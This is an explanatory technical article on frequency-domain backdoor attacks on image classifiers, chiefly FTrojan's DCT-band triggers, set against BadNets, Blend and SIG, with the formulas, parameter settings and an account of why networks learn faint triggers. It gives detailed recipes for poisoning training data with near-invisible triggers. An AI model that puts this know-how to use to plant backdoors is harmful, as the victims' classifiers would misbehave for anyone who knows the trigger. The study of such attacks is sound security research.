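# Frequency-domain backdoor attacks on image classifiers: how DCT-band triggers are built and why they are hard to see

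## Backdoors, poisoned training data and images as sums of waves

A backdoor in an image classifier is a behaviour that an attacker plants in the model and that appears only when the input contains a chosen signal, called the trigger. The classifier works normally on ordinary photographs, but if a photograph carries the trigger, it returns the target label, a class the attacker picked in advance, whatever the picture shows. For example, a road-sign classifier with a backdoor might label any stop sign with a certain sticker as a speed limit sign and read every other sign correctly.

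In a frequency-domain backdoor attack, the trigger is a small change to the wave patterns that add up to an image, whereas older attacks drew a mark on the image's pixels. The best-documented example is FTrojan. Wang, Yao and colleagues presented it as the first of its kind in *Backdoor Attack through Frequency Domain* (2021). FTrojan adds a fixed amount to a few coefficients of the discrete cosine transform (DCT), a standard way to write an image as a sum of cosine waves. The attack combines two older ideas, poisoned training data and the description of images by frequency.

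### How poisoned data plants a backdoor

A classifier learns from labelled examples. Training adjusts the network's weights until its outputs match the labels, and the procedure has no means of telling a useful regularity from a planted one. Data poisoning exploits this in four steps:

1. The attacker obtains some of the images that will end up in a training set, for example by contributing to a public collection.
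2. The attacker adds the trigger to each of them and usually changes their labels to the target label.
3. Someone else, unaware of the change, trains a classifier on the whole set.
4. Once the classifier is in use, the attacker adds the same trigger to any image and receives the target label.

In step 3, the network learns to respond to the trigger mainly because the poisoned images have been relabelled. Suppose the target label is "ship" and one poisoned image shows a dog. Nothing about the dog supports that label, and the same is true of the poisoned images of cats and lorries. The trigger is the one thing these images have in common, so the easiest way for the network to fit their labels is to treat the trigger as a sign of a ship. The injection rate is the proportion of training images that carry the trigger.

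In Wang and colleagues' threat model, the set of powers they assume the attacker has, the attacker can access part of the training data but not the network's parameters. They consider this realistic when the victim outsources training or collects images from open repositories that the attacker has poisoned. *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2017) assumes a weaker attacker, who knows neither the network nor the rest of the training set and can only slip in a few images, as an insider on a data-collection team could.

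Other attackers control the training itself. *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) studies a user who sends a dataset and a network design to an outside company and gets back trained weights. The company may poison the data, change the learning rate or set weights by hand, and the user can check only the trained network's accuracy on held-out images. The survey *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) separates dataset poisoning from attacks that tamper with a finished model's weights and from attacks that inject a perturbation only at inference, when the model is in use.

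A trigger has to be better hidden when the attacker only poisons the data, because the victim has the poisoned images on disk and can look through them, whereas a user who outsources training never sees them. The attacker also cannot tune the trigger to the victim's network, which does not exist yet. In *An Invisible Black-box Backdoor Attack through Frequency Domain*, the 2022 conference version of the FTrojan paper, Wang, Yao and colleagues acknowledge that earlier attacks had already achieved invisible triggers, but only with control over training and knowledge of the model. They claim that FTrojan achieves invisibility without either.

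### What the attacker wants, and how researchers measure it

The FTrojan papers name three aims for a backdoor attack: efficacy (the trigger works), specificity (the model behaves normally without the trigger) and fidelity (a triggered image still looks like the original). Wang and colleagues cite earlier work for the claim that no attack can fully achieve all three at once, so comparing attacks means comparing how they trade these aims off against each other.

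The attack success rate (ASR) measures an attack's effectiveness as the share of triggered test images that the model assigns to the target label. Images that already belong to the target class count as successes when the model classifies them correctly, so an accurate model with no backdoor would score about 10% on ten classes of equal size. Some experimenters therefore leave the target class out of the count.

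Benign accuracy (BA), the backdoored model's accuracy on clean test images, measures specificity. It is useful mainly when compared with the accuracy of the same network trained on unpoisoned data, because a visible drop would warn the owner.

Fidelity is harder, and Wang and colleagues call its measurement an open problem. They report several scores, of which two are standard in image processing. The peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) starts from the mean squared error (MSE): subtract the two images pixel by pixel, square the differences and average them. For pixel values from 0 to 255,

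$$\text{PSNR} = 10\,\log_{10}\frac{255^2}{\text{MSE}}.$$

PSNR is measured in decibels, and a higher value means the image is closer to the original. Changing every pixel by 1 gives an MSE of 1 and a PSNR of 48.1 dB, while changing every pixel by 10 raises the MSE to 100 and lowers the PSNR to 28.1 dB.

The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares small windows of the two images, $x$ and $y$, in brightness, contrast and structure, and multiplies the results:

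$$\text{SSIM} = \frac{C_1+2\mu_x\mu_y}{\mu_x^2+\mu_y^2+C_1}\cdot\frac{C_2+2\sigma_x\sigma_y}{\sigma_x^2+\sigma_y^2+C_2}\cdot\frac{C_3+\sigma_{xy}}{\sigma_x\sigma_y+C_3}.$$

Here $\mu$ is the mean of a window, $\sigma$ its standard deviation and $\sigma_{xy}$ the covariance of the two windows. The constants prevent division by zero. *Supplementary Material for An Invisible Black-box Backdoor Attack through Frequency Domain* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2022) uses $C_1=(0.01\times255)^2\approx6.5$, $C_2=(0.03\times255)^2\approx58.5$ and $C_3=C_2/2$. Identical images score 1. The formula printed in the paper omits the 2 in the first numerator, which would give them a score of about one half.

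PSNR and SSIM can disagree sharply. Raising every pixel in a flat grey window from 100 to 110 gives a PSNR of 28.1 dB and an SSIM of 0.995. Random noise that moves each pixel up or down by 10 gives the same PSNR, but it reduces the contrast term in SSIM, which lowers the SSIM to about 0.37. PSNR depends only on the total amount of change, while SSIM also depends on whether the change adds texture.

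### Three triggers drawn in pixels

BadNets, the attack of Gu and colleagues, uses a small solid patch. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, they lit up a single pixel or a small pattern in the bottom right corner, which is always dark in the clean images. They added marked copies of randomly chosen digits to the training set, with the labels they wanted, and retrained the network. For the single pixel, they tried all 90 ways of turning one digit into another. The error on clean digits rose by at most 0.17 percentage points, and the network failed to give the attacker's label to at most 0.09% of marked digits.

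They then moved to American traffic signs, with a yellow square the size of a Post-it note as the trigger. The resulting detector classified 90.3% of marked stop signs as speed-limit signs, while its average accuracy on clean signs was 89.3%, against 90.0% for a detector without the backdoor. When they stuck a real Post-it note on a stop sign near their office and photographed it, the detector classified it as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

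This attack achieves the first two aims almost perfectly but fails on the third, because anyone who looks through the training images will find stop signs with yellow squares on them, labeled as speed limit signs.

The attack now known as Blend, from Chen and colleagues, spreads the trigger over the whole picture. It mixes a fixed image $k$ into the original $x$ with a blend ratio $\alpha$:

$$x' = \alpha k + (1-\alpha)x.$$

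With $\alpha=0.2$, a pixel of value 100 under a trigger pixel of value 200 becomes 120. The researchers tried a Hello Kitty cartoon and random noise as triggers on a face-recognition network, using a dataset of about 600,000 images. At this ratio, the cartoon is clearly visible as a watermark, but the noise is hard to notice.

The attacker can blend in the noise at different ratios in training and at test time, and the backdoor's success depends heavily on the test-time ratio. With 115 poisoned images and noise at a ratio of 0.2, accuracy on clean faces was 97.82%, compared with 97.83% for the clean model. The backdoor worked on 97.43% of test faces when the test-time ratio was 0.5, but on only 53.74% at 0.2, the ratio used in the poisoned images, and 1.83% at 0.1. With 1,154 poisoned images, the success rate at 0.2 rose to 93.15%. An attacker who poisons few images therefore has to alter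 the test picture heavily for the backdoor to work reliably.

Barni, Kallas and Tondi (2019), in *A new Backdoor Attack in CNNs by training set corruption*, went after a different giveaway, the wrong labels. Their attack, usually called SIG, marks only images that already belong to the target class and leaves the labels alone. This is a clean-label attack. For traffic signs the trigger is a sine wave running across the image, with the same value added to every pixel of a column $j$:

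$$v(i,j) = \Delta\,\sin\!\left(\frac{2\pi j f}{m}\right).$$

Here $m$ is the image's width in pixels, $\Delta=20$ is the height of the wave and $f=6$ is the number of full cycles from left to right. The result is soft vertical stripes.

Correct labels make the attack harder. A speed-limit sign with stripes still looks like a speed-limit sign, so the network can learn to classify it correctly without using the stripes. Barni and colleagues had to add the trigger to a large part of the target class, 20% in the traffic-sign tests, and often needed a stronger wave at test time than in training. On MNIST, where the trigger was a gentle brightness ramp, the success rate fell rapidly when they marked less than 20% of the class. They describe the sine wave on traffic signs as almost, though not perfectly, invisible.

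Wang and colleagues later tested BadNets, using their own implementation, and SIG, using a publicly available one, on CIFAR-10, a collection of 32 × 32 pixel colour photographs. BadNets, with a white 4 × 4 block as its trigger, scored 23.8 dB in PSNR and 0.941 in SSIM. SIG scored 25.2 dB and 0.871. Its PSNR is close to the 25.1 dB that the formula gives for a sine wave of height 20, which has a mean square of 200. The two attacks distort the image by about the same total amount, but BadNets changes 16 pixels a lot while SIG changes nearly all of them a little. BadNets scores higher on SSIM because most of the windows SSIM compares don't include the block. A person would probably still notice the block first, so no single score is enough to judge how visible a trigger is.

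Based on this record, Wang and colleagues speculate that a network can learn a trigger designed in pixels only if the trigger is prominent enough for people to see. Blend's random noise is a partial counterexample, because a network can learn it even when it is faint enough to be hard to see. But faint noise was unreliable at test time unless the attacker poisoned many more images, which fits this explanation. Wang and colleagues therefore designed their trigger in a different representation of the image.

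### An image as a sum of cosine patterns

An image can be described in the spatial domain, by its pixel values, or in the frequency domain, by the strengths of a fixed set of wave patterns. Either description can be computed from the other, so both hold the same information. The SIG attack adds one wave to an image, while the discrete cosine transform (DCT) represents the whole image as a sum of waves.

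A single row of $N$ pixels is the easiest case. The type-II DCT, the variant that FTrojan uses, turns the pixel values $x(0),\dots,x(N-1)$ into $N$ coefficients:

$$X(k) = c(k)\sum_{n=0}^{N-1} x(n)\cos\frac{\pi(2n+1)k}{2N},\qquad c(0)=\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{N}},\quad c(k)=\sqrt{\tfrac{2}{N}}\ \text{ for } k\ge 1.$$

Each coefficient measures how strongly the row resembles one cosine pattern. The pattern is constant for $k=0$, falls once across the row for $k=1$, and oscillates faster as $k$ increases. The table lists the values of the four patterns for a row of four pixels, multiplied by the factor $c(k)$, and the coefficients of two rows of pixels.

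| k | Pattern | Row A: 100, 110, 130, 150 | Row B: 100, 150, 110, 130 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500, 0.500, 0.500, 0.500 | 245.0 | 245.0 |
| 1 | 0.653, 0.271, −0.271, −0.653 | −38.1 | −8.8 |
| 2 | 0.500, −0.500, −0.500, 0.500 | 5.0 | −15.0 |
| 3 | 0.271, −0.653, 0.653, −0.271 | −0.5 | −34.2 |

A coefficient is the sum of each pixel times the pattern's value at the same position. For row A and $k=2$, that is 50 − 55 − 65 + 75 = 5. Multiplying each pattern by its coefficient and adding the results recovers the row. The first pixel of row A is 245.0 × 0.500 − 38.1 × 0.653 + 5.0 × 0.500 − 0.5 × 0.271, which is 100 up to rounding.

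Both rows contain the same four values, in different orders. The values in row A rise steadily, and its coefficients shrink towards zero as the patterns get finer. The values in row B jump up and down, and its largest coefficient, apart from the average, is for the finest pattern.

The factors $c(k)$ give every pattern a length of 1, meaning that its squared values sum to 1. As a result, the transform preserves the sum of squares, which engineers call the energy. For row A, the squared pixels add up to 61,500, and so do the squared coefficients before rounding. A change to the coefficients has the same total squared size as the change it causes in the pixels, so the PSNR can be calculated from either. Both the preprint by Wang and colleagues and the later supplement give the second factor as $2/\sqrt{N}$, which would make the patterns too long, and the energies would no longer match.

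For a two-dimensional block of $N_1\times N_2$ pixels the transform applies the same operation along both directions:

$$X(k_1,k_2)=c(k_1)\,c(k_2)\sum_{r=0}^{N_1-1}\cos\frac{\pi(2r+1)k_1}{2N_1}\sum_{s=0}^{N_2-1}x(r,s)\cos\frac{\pi(2s+1)k_2}{2N_2},$$

where $x(r,s)$ is the pixel in row $r$ and column $s$, and each factor $c$ uses the block's size in its own direction. A block of 32 × 32 pixels, FTrojan's default, yields 1,024 coefficients, which fit into a square map of the same size. Researchers also call each position $(k_1,k_2)$ a frequency band. The upper left corner, (0, 0), holds the block's average level. Frequencies rise towards the right and towards the bottom, and the lower right corner, (31, 31), holds the finest checkered pattern the block can carry. Middle frequencies lie around the diagonal that runs from lower left to upper right. (The text of the conference paper has the direction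 reversed; the preprint has it right.)

In photographs, most of the energy is in the upper left of this map. In *Rethinking the Backdoor Attacks' Triggers*, Zeng, Park and colleagues (2021) averaged the DCT maps of 10,000 CIFAR-10 images and found that strength was greatest at low frequencies and fell steadily towards high ones. Older studies they cite found that the average spectrum of natural images roughly follows $1/f^{\alpha}$, where $f$ is the frequency along one axis and $\alpha$ is about 2, so doubling the frequency cuts the strength to about a quarter. This happens for the same reason that rows A and B differ. Colours in a photograph mostly change gradually, as across a sky or a cheek, so neighbouring pixels tend to be alike. Sudden jumps occur at edges, which take up little of the picture.

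The DCT is also linear, meaning that the transform of a sum is the sum of the transforms, so adding a trigger to an image adds the trigger's coefficients to the image's. A small patch with hard edges covers few pixels but is made up of many waves, including fine ones that contribute little to photographs.

### Brightness, colour and JPEG

A colour image normally consists of three channels, red, green and blue (RGB), and each of them mixes information about brightness with information about colour. A different set of three separates the two. The brightness channel, Y, is a weighted average,

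$$Y = 0.299R + 0.587G + 0.114B,$$

in which green counts most. The other two, U and V, are the chrominance channels. They hold differences between the colours, with weights that sum to zero or nearly so, and a grey pixel therefore has almost no chrominance however light or dark it is. The supplement by Wang and colleagues lists

$$U = 0.596R - 0.272G - 0.321B,\qquad V = 0.212R - 0.523G + 0.311B,$$

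here with the sign of the last term corrected. Strictly speaking these weights belong to YIQ, a sister system from American analogue television, but they perform the same separation. FTrojan places its trigger in the two chrominance channels, because the eye is less sensitive to fine detail there, and then converts the image back to RGB.

JPEG, the most common format for photographs, also uses the DCT. An encoder typically separates brightness from color, cuts each channel into blocks of 8 × 8 pixels and applies the type-II DCT to each block. It then rounds the coefficients, usually more coarsely for fine patterns than for broad ones, so many of the coefficients for fine patterns become zero and take up little space in the file. Because FTrojan works on larger blocks, each of its patterns covers sixteen JPEG blocks of the full-size image.

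## From a changed coefficient to a pattern of pixels

To mark an image, FTrojan converts it into DCT coefficients, changes a few of them and converts it back. Wang and colleagues divide the procedure into five steps:

1. Convert the image from red, green and blue to brightness (Y) and chrominance (U and V).
2. Cut U and V into separate blocks of 32 × 32 pixels and apply the DCT to each block.
3. In every block, add a fixed number, the magnitude, to each of the chosen coefficients.
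4. Apply the inverse DCT to turn the coefficients back into U and V values.
5. Convert these, together with the untouched Y channel, back to RGB, the form in which classifiers normally receive images.

By default, FTrojan changes two coefficients in each block, one in the middle of the frequency range at (15, 15) and one at the upper end at (31, 31). The magnitude of the change is 30 for the small images of MNIST, CIFAR-10 and GTSRB, a collection of German traffic signs. It is 50 for the 224 × 224 pixel images from ImageNet, a large photograph collection, and PubFig, a set of faces from the internet. MNIST images have only a grey channel, so the trigger goes there after the images are padded from 28 × 28 to 32 × 32 pixels. The injection rate is 5%, and the target label is class 8 in every dataset.

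Most of these settings are compromises. A high-frequency trigger is hard to see, but a smoothing filter can erase it. A low-frequency trigger survives smoothing but shows up as blotches if its magnitude is too large. Wang and colleagues therefore use one coefficient from the middle of the frequency range and one from the top. A larger magnitude is easier for the network to learn and harder to filter out, but also easier for people and defences to notice. Very large blocks take longer to compute, while very small ones distort the image more. Wang and colleagues say they chose the U and V colour channels because the eye is poor at seeing fine colour detail and because a change in either channel reaches all three RGB channels that the network takes as input.

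### What one coefficient does to the pixels

The effect of step 3 is easiest to follow on a row of four pixels. Row A again has the values 100, 110, 130 and 150, and row B has the same values in the order 100, 150, 110 and 130. An attacker adds 10 to the coefficient for $k=2$ in each row. The pattern for $k=2$ is 0.5, −0.5, −0.5, 0.5, so the inverse DCT turns the extra 10 into a change of 5, −5, −5, 5. Row A becomes 105, 105, 125, 155 and row B becomes 105, 145, 105, 135. Both rows change by the same amounts in the same places, even though they look quite different.

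The same thing happens in a two-dimensional block of $N \times N$ pixels. The inverse DCT is

$$x(r,s)=\sum_{k_1=0}^{N-1}\sum_{k_2=0}^{N-1}c(k_1)\,c(k_2)\,X(k_1,k_2)\cos\frac{\pi(2r+1)k_1}{2N}\cos\frac{\pi(2s+1)k_2}{2N}.$$

Adding $m$ to a single coefficient changes a single term of this sum. If neither index is zero, both factors $c$ equal $\sqrt{2/N}$, and their product is $2/N$. The pixel in row $r$ and column $s$ therefore changes by

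$$p(r,s)=m\cdot\frac{2}{N}\cdot\cos\frac{\pi(2r+1)k_1}{2N}\cdot\cos\frac{\pi(2s+1)k_2}{2N}.$$

The right-hand side contains the magnitude, the block size, the band and the position of the pixel. It doesn't contain the image. This is the linearity of the DCT at work. If $D$ stands for the transform and $e$ for a block of coefficients with a 1 at $(k_1,k_2)$ and zeros everywhere else, then

$$D^{-1}\big(D(x)+m\,e\big)=x+m\,D^{-1}(e).$$

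The conversions between RGB and YUV are also linear, so in exact arithmetic the five steps amount to adding one fixed pattern to the image. Wang and colleagues point out that an attacker can compute this pattern once and add it to any number of images without running the transforms again. Because the pattern is fixed, a defender who obtains a marked image and its clean original can subtract one from the other to find the trigger for every image of that size.

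In the 2021 preprint, Wang and colleagues added that the attack could run in real time and even in the physical world, with the pattern on a nearly transparent film. They reported no experiment with such a film, and the conference version omits the idea. It would be difficult to carry out because the camera would have to record differences of a few brightness levels, and each spot on the film would have to line up with the right pixel.

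Because the DCT is linear, FTrojan's trigger can also be written as a pattern of pixels. The network receives pixels, and an attacker who had never heard of the DCT could draw exactly the same pattern by hand. In this respect FTrojan closely resembles SIG, Barni and colleagues' sine-wave attack. On a 32-pixel image, most of SIG's wave lies near band (0, 12), while FTrojan's waves are finer, much weaker, and confined to colour. Any advantage FTrojan has must come from its particular pattern, and the DCT is a convenient way to find such a pattern. Wang and colleagues instead blame the visibility of earlier triggers on their design in pixels.

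### How large the change is

With $N=32$ and $m=30$, the factor in front of the cosines is $30\times 2/32=1.875$. A cosine never exceeds 1, so changing one coefficient by 30 moves a chrominance pixel by at most 1.875 levels. For comparison, brightness runs from 0 to 255.

The total size of the change follows from the fact that the DCT preserves the sum of squares, a case of Parseval's theorem. In the coefficients, the attacker has made one change of size $m$, so

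$$\sum_{r,s}p(r,s)^2=m^2=900.$$

Dividing that by the 1,024 pixels of a block gives a mean square of 0.88. The cosines give the same result, since the square of a cosine averages one half across the block in each direction and the mean square is therefore $1.875^2\times\tfrac12\times\tfrac12$. This value is the same for every band with two nonzero indices, and moving the trigger to a finer or coarser pattern does not alter the total change.

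An attacker who changed one pixel by 30 would also produce a squared change of 900, but all of it would be in that pixel. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Twin Trigger Generative Networks for Backdoor Attacks against Object Detection*, illustrate this contrast with a 3 × 3 pixel image. A mark concentrated in a corner of the image spreads over the whole frequency map, and a mark concentrated in one low-frequency coefficient spreads over the whole image. FTrojan uses the second effect at higher frequencies.

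The patterns for (15, 15) and (31, 31) are orthogonal, meaning their pixel-by-pixel products sum to zero. Their squared changes therefore add without a cross term, to 1,800 per block, or a mean square of 1.76. Together they change any pixel by at most 3.75 levels. SIG's sine wave, with a mean square of 200, has over a hundred times as much energy.

The table shows how the numbers depend on the magnitude and the block size.

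| Block | Magnitude | Peak from one coefficient, at most | Mean square, one coefficient | Mean square, two coefficients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 × 32 | 30 | 1.875 | 0.88 | 1.76 |
| 32 × 32 | 50 | 3.125 | 2.44 | 4.88 |
| 16 × 16 | 30 | 3.75 | 3.52 | 7.03 |
| 8 × 8 | 30 | 7.5 | 14.06 | 28.13 |

Halving the side of the block doubles the peak and quadruples the mean square, because the same addition to a coefficient now falls on a quarter as many pixels. Wang and colleagues tested smaller blocks and found that the attack success rate hardly changed. On CIFAR-10, the PSNR fell from 40.9 dB with 32 × 32 blocks to 36.1 dB with 16 × 16 and 30.3 dB with 8 × 8, although they describe the fidelity as similar. The squared error with 8 × 8 blocks was therefore more than eleven times as large as with 32 × 32. It is unclear which bands they used in this test. The default bands are (15, 15) and (31,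 31), but a 16 × 16 block has only the first, and an 8 × 8 block has neither because its indices only go up to 7.

All these figures assume a factor of $\sqrt{2/N}$ in each direction, not the misprinted $2/\sqrt{N}$. Li and colleagues print the correct factor and note that it makes the transform orthogonal, which Parseval's theorem requires. *Imperceptible and Multi-channel Backdoor Attack against Deep Neural Networks* (2022) uses 8 × 8 pixel blocks and puts 1/4 in front of the double sum, which equals the product of the two factors, $2/N$, when $N=8$.

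The misprint matters to anyone who works out the trigger from the printed formula. With $2/\sqrt N$ in each direction, the forward transform would make every coefficient with two nonzero indices twice as large as it should be. The matching inverse would then halve the effect of adding 30, giving a peak of 0.94 levels. Wang and colleagues' measurements suggest that their experiments used the right factor. In one variant of the attack, they skipped the colour conversion and added the trigger directly to the red, green and blue channels. On CIFAR-10 this gave a PSNR of 45.7 dB, the value expected from a mean square of 1.76. A pattern half as strong would have given 51.7 dB.

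### What the patterns look like

Each two-dimensional pattern is a wave down the rows multiplied by a wave across the columns, so you only need to know one row of values for each band. The table gives the cosines at some of the pixels in the left half of a block.

| Pixel | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 12 | 13 | 14 | 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| k = 15 | 0.74 | −0.60 | −0.86 | 0.43 | 0.90 | 0.51 | −0.80 | −0.67 |
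| k = 31 | 0.05 | −0.15 | 0.24 | −0.34 | 0.94 | −0.97 | 0.99 | −1.00 |

For $k=31$ the sign changes at every pixel, and the strength grows from almost nothing at the edge to full size in the middle. A little trigonometry shows why:

$$\cos\frac{31\pi(2n+1)}{64}=(-1)^n\sin\frac{\pi(2n+1)}{64}.$$

The factor $(-1)^n$ makes the sign alternate from one pixel to the next, and the sine rises and falls once over the 32 pixels. In two dimensions, the result is a checkerboard with squares one pixel wide, strongest at the centre of the block and fading towards the edges. At magnitude 30, the central pixels change by 1.87 levels and the corner pixels by less than 0.005.

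For $k=15$ the wave completes seven and a half cycles in 32 pixels, so it repeats about every 4.3 pixels. The (15, 15) pattern looks like a coarser, blurred checkerboard of alternating positive and negative blobs, each about two pixels wide, and it does not fade at the edges.

To find the combined change at a pixel, multiply the row's value by the column's value for each band, add the two products and multiply by 1.875. At row 12 and column 12 this gives

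$$1.875\times(0.904^2+0.942^2)\approx3.19.$$

This is the largest change anywhere in the block. It stays below the limit of 3.75 because the two patterns peak at different pixels.

The conference paper reverses the frequency order, so a reader who follows it would wrongly expect (31, 31) to be a gradual change of colour across the image. The published formulas also let the indices run up to 32, when they should stop at 31. For $k=32$ the cosine is zero at every pixel, so adding to that coefficient would have no effect.

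Both default bands have odd indices. Li and colleagues show that a cosine pattern with an odd index changes sign when reflected about the middle of the block. Flipping a marked image left to right therefore reverses the sign of the trigger at every pixel. Rotating the image by 180 degrees reverses the sign twice, which leaves the trigger unchanged. Shifting the image sideways by one pixel nearly reverses the (31, 31) checkerboard but changes the (15, 15) blobs in a less regular way. Many training programs flip and shift images at random, so a network may train on several versions of the same trigger.

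A 224 × 224 pixel image has seven rows of seven blocks. FTrojan puts the same pattern in all 49, so the trigger repeats every 32 pixels in both directions. The (31, 31) part, if amplified until visible, would look like a grid of 49 checkered patches with faint gaps between them. The (15, 15) part would cover the whole picture, with a slight seam at each block boundary because the wave restarts there before finishing its last cycle.

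Tiling leaves the mean square unchanged. At magnitude 50, the two coefficients add 5,000 to the sum of squares in each block, or 245,000 across the whole channel. Dividing by the channel's 50,176 pixels gives a mean square of 4.88, the same as for a single block.

### From chrominance back to colour

Step 5 turns the pattern into a colour change. The supplement's formulas for this, with one sign corrected, are

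$$R=Y+0.956U+0.620V,$$
$$G=Y-0.272U-0.647V,$$
$$B=Y-1.108U+1.705V.$$

FTrojan adds the same $p$ to U and to V. Red therefore changes by $1.576p$, green by $-0.919p$ and blue by $0.597p$. Weighted as they are in the brightness formula, these three changes cancel:

$$0.299\times1.576-0.587\times0.919+0.114\times0.597\approx0.$$

The pixel becomes slightly pinker where $p$ is positive and slightly greener where $p$ is negative, without getting lighter or darker. At the strongest pixel, with $p=3.19$, red rises by 5.0 levels, green falls by 2.9 and blue rises by 1.9. The largest change in the finished image is therefore 5.0 levels, compared with 3.19 in the chrominance channels. Unlike the DCT, the colour conversion does not preserve the sum of squares, and the mean squared change over the three RGB channels is about 2.2.

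The corrected sign is in the last term of the formula for blue, which Wang and colleagues print as $-1.705V$. Used as printed, this formula and the one for V, which is also misprinted, would discolour the image before any trigger was added. A grey pixel with the value 100 in all three channels would become 62, 140 and 206, a fairly strong blue, after being converted and converted back.

Using YIQ weights under the name YUV also affects the trigger, because the two systems measure colour along different axes. With the standard YUV weights, adding $p$ to U and V would change red by about $1.14p$, green by $-0.98p$ and blue by $2.03p$. The trigger would then lean towards violet, and its mean square over the RGB channels would be about 3.7. Reproducing the reported fidelity therefore requires checking which conversion the code performs.

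### When the change depends on the image

The pixel pattern stays exactly the same only if every step is linear and no values are clipped. Ordinary image files violate these conditions in two ways.

Image files normally store whole numbers, so the changed pixel values have to be rounded. If the attacker rounds only once, at the end, the pattern is still the same for every image, because adding 0.3 to any whole number and rounding gives back the original number. But the pattern becomes coarser. If one coefficient in a grey channel, such as MNIST's, is changed by 30, rounding reduces 416 of the block's 1,024 pixel changes to zero and turns the rest into changes of one or two levels. If both coefficients are changed by 4 or less, every pixel changes by less than half a level, so the rounded image is identical to the original.

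Some image software also rounds the Y, U and V values during the conversion, which adds a small error that depends on each pixel's colour. Each marked image then differs from its original by the trigger plus this error, so the difference is no longer exactly the same from one image to the next.

The other is clipping, in which software cuts off pixel values below 0 or above 255. On a pure white area, the strongest positive pixel of the trigger should gain red and blue and lose green. But red and blue are already at 255, so only green changes, and the pixel gets darker by about 1.7 levels. At the strongest negative pixel, red and blue fall but green can't rise, which darkens it by the same amount. So a trigger that should affect only colour also changes brightness. MNIST is an extreme case, because most of each picture is black. Clipping removes the negative half of the pattern from the black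 background and leaves only faint grey dots. On the white parts of the digit it removes the positive half instead, so the change follows the shape of the digit.

Clipping matters less for ordinary photographs because most of their pixels are far enough from 0 and 255 to change by five levels. Overexposed skies and deep shadows are the likely exceptions.

The fixed pattern also requires the attacker to add to a coefficient. Some frequency-domain attacks instead replace it with a set value $m$, so the change, $m-X(k_1,k_2)$, depends on the original coefficient. In row A, the coefficient for $k=2$ is 5, and setting it to 10 changes the pixels by 2.5, −2.5, −2.5, 2.5. In row B it is −15, so the same setting changes them by 12.5, −12.5, −12.5, 12.5, five times as much. The visible disturbance therefore varies between images, even though every marked image has the same value in that band. *FreqDoor*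 (2026), an attack on models that process images together with text, mixes some of the frequency strengths of a second picture into the clean one, so the change depends on both pictures.

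## How a network learns so faint a signal

FTrojan changes each pixel by a few levels at most, yet in Wang and colleagues' tests nearly every marked image received the target label. A network can learn so faint a signal because it combines evidence from all the pixels, and the trigger adds the same small change in the same places in every poisoned image.

### Why small changes add up

A detector for the trigger only has to compute a block's DCT coefficient for band (31, 31), which is a weighted sum of the block's pixels. A trigger of magnitude 30 raises this coefficient by 30. If the coefficient averages zero in clean images, with a standard deviation of 3, then it averages 30 in marked images, ten standard deviations away, although no pixel has changed by more than 1.875 levels. If the standard deviation were 60, the same trigger would shift the coefficient by only half a standard deviation,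 and a cut-off halfway between the two averages would misclassify about 40% of images. How easily the trigger can be detected therefore depends on its strength relative to how much clean images vary in the same band.

Training favours such a detector because the trigger is the same in every poisoned image. In the simplest classifier, a single weighted sum of the pixels, each training image changes the weights in proportion to its pixel values and the current error. At a 5% injection rate, 2,500 of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images are poisoned. If the errors are similar, the trigger's total contribution to the weights is about 2,500 times its contribution from one image. The dogs, cats and lorries in those images change the weights in different directions, so their contributions partly cancel. If they were unrelated random patterns, their total contribution would be only about 50 times that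 of a single image, because it would grow with the square root of the number of images.

The trigger also predicts the target label perfectly, whereas ordinary features such as wings or wheels are less reliable. *Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling* (2026) gives a similar explanation for why an extra, shallow branch added to a network learns the poisoned images before the deep part does. The paper attributes this to the consistent training signal from poisoned images, and adds that a shallow branch learns simple rules quickly and that an attention mechanism strengthens the effect.

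Convolutional networks, the type that Wang and colleagues attacked, don't start with a weighted sum over a whole block. They slide small filters across the image, often only three pixels wide. Such a filter can still respond strongly to a fine pattern. One example is

$$\begin{pmatrix}1&-2&1\\-2&4&-2\\1&-2&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

This filter gives zero on a flat area, on a steady gradient and on a straight horizontal or vertical edge. At the centre of FTrojan's (31, 31) checkerboard, where neighbouring pixels change by about 1.87 levels in opposite directions, it gives about 30 or −30, with the sign alternating from one position to the next. Most networks set negative responses to zero and later pool the positive ones over larger areas, so the total stays high. Flipping the image or shifting it by a pixel mostly changes which positions respond and hardly affects the pooled total. A network can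 therefore recognise the trigger even if training flips images at random.

Wang and colleagues likewise credit the convolution operation, citing earlier studies, but they did not examine which filters their backdoored networks had learned.

### Fine detail that people overlook

Networks trained on ordinary photographs already use some detail that people barely see. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *High-frequency Component Helps Explain the Generalization of Convolutional Neural Networks*, split CIFAR-10 images into a low-frequency and a high-frequency part. They show eight test images for which a trained ResNet-18 classified the high-frequency part correctly and the low-frequency part wrongly. To a person, the low-frequency part looks almost the same as the original, while the high-frequency part is hard to make out. The examples were selected, so they show that the effect exists but not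 how common it is.

The same researchers also trained networks on only the high or only the low frequencies of each image. The high-frequency networks reached 94% to 99% accuracy on their training images, depending on the cutoff between the two bands. On ordinary test images, they reached at most 20%, and with most cutoffs only about 10%, the rate expected from guessing. The low-frequency networks reached 62% to 77% on the same test images. Fine detail was therefore enough to fit the training labels, but not enough to classify new natural images reliably.

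Wang, Wu and colleagues found that a network trained with correct labels learned low frequencies first. When they shuffled the labels, so that neither low nor high frequencies predicted them, this preference disappeared. They conjecture that the network starts with low frequencies because these reduce the error fastest. If so, the network should also readily learn a high-frequency signal that predicts its label perfectly, such as FTrojan's trigger.

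*Investigating and Explaining the Frequency Bias in Image Classification* (2022) found that networks trained on CIFAR-10 considerably suppressed high frequencies, and that their learned features separated the classes better at low and middle ones. This seems to conflict with a network learning a faint high-frequency trigger, but the finest detail is of little use for classifying clean photographs, while it does help a network fit poisoned training data.

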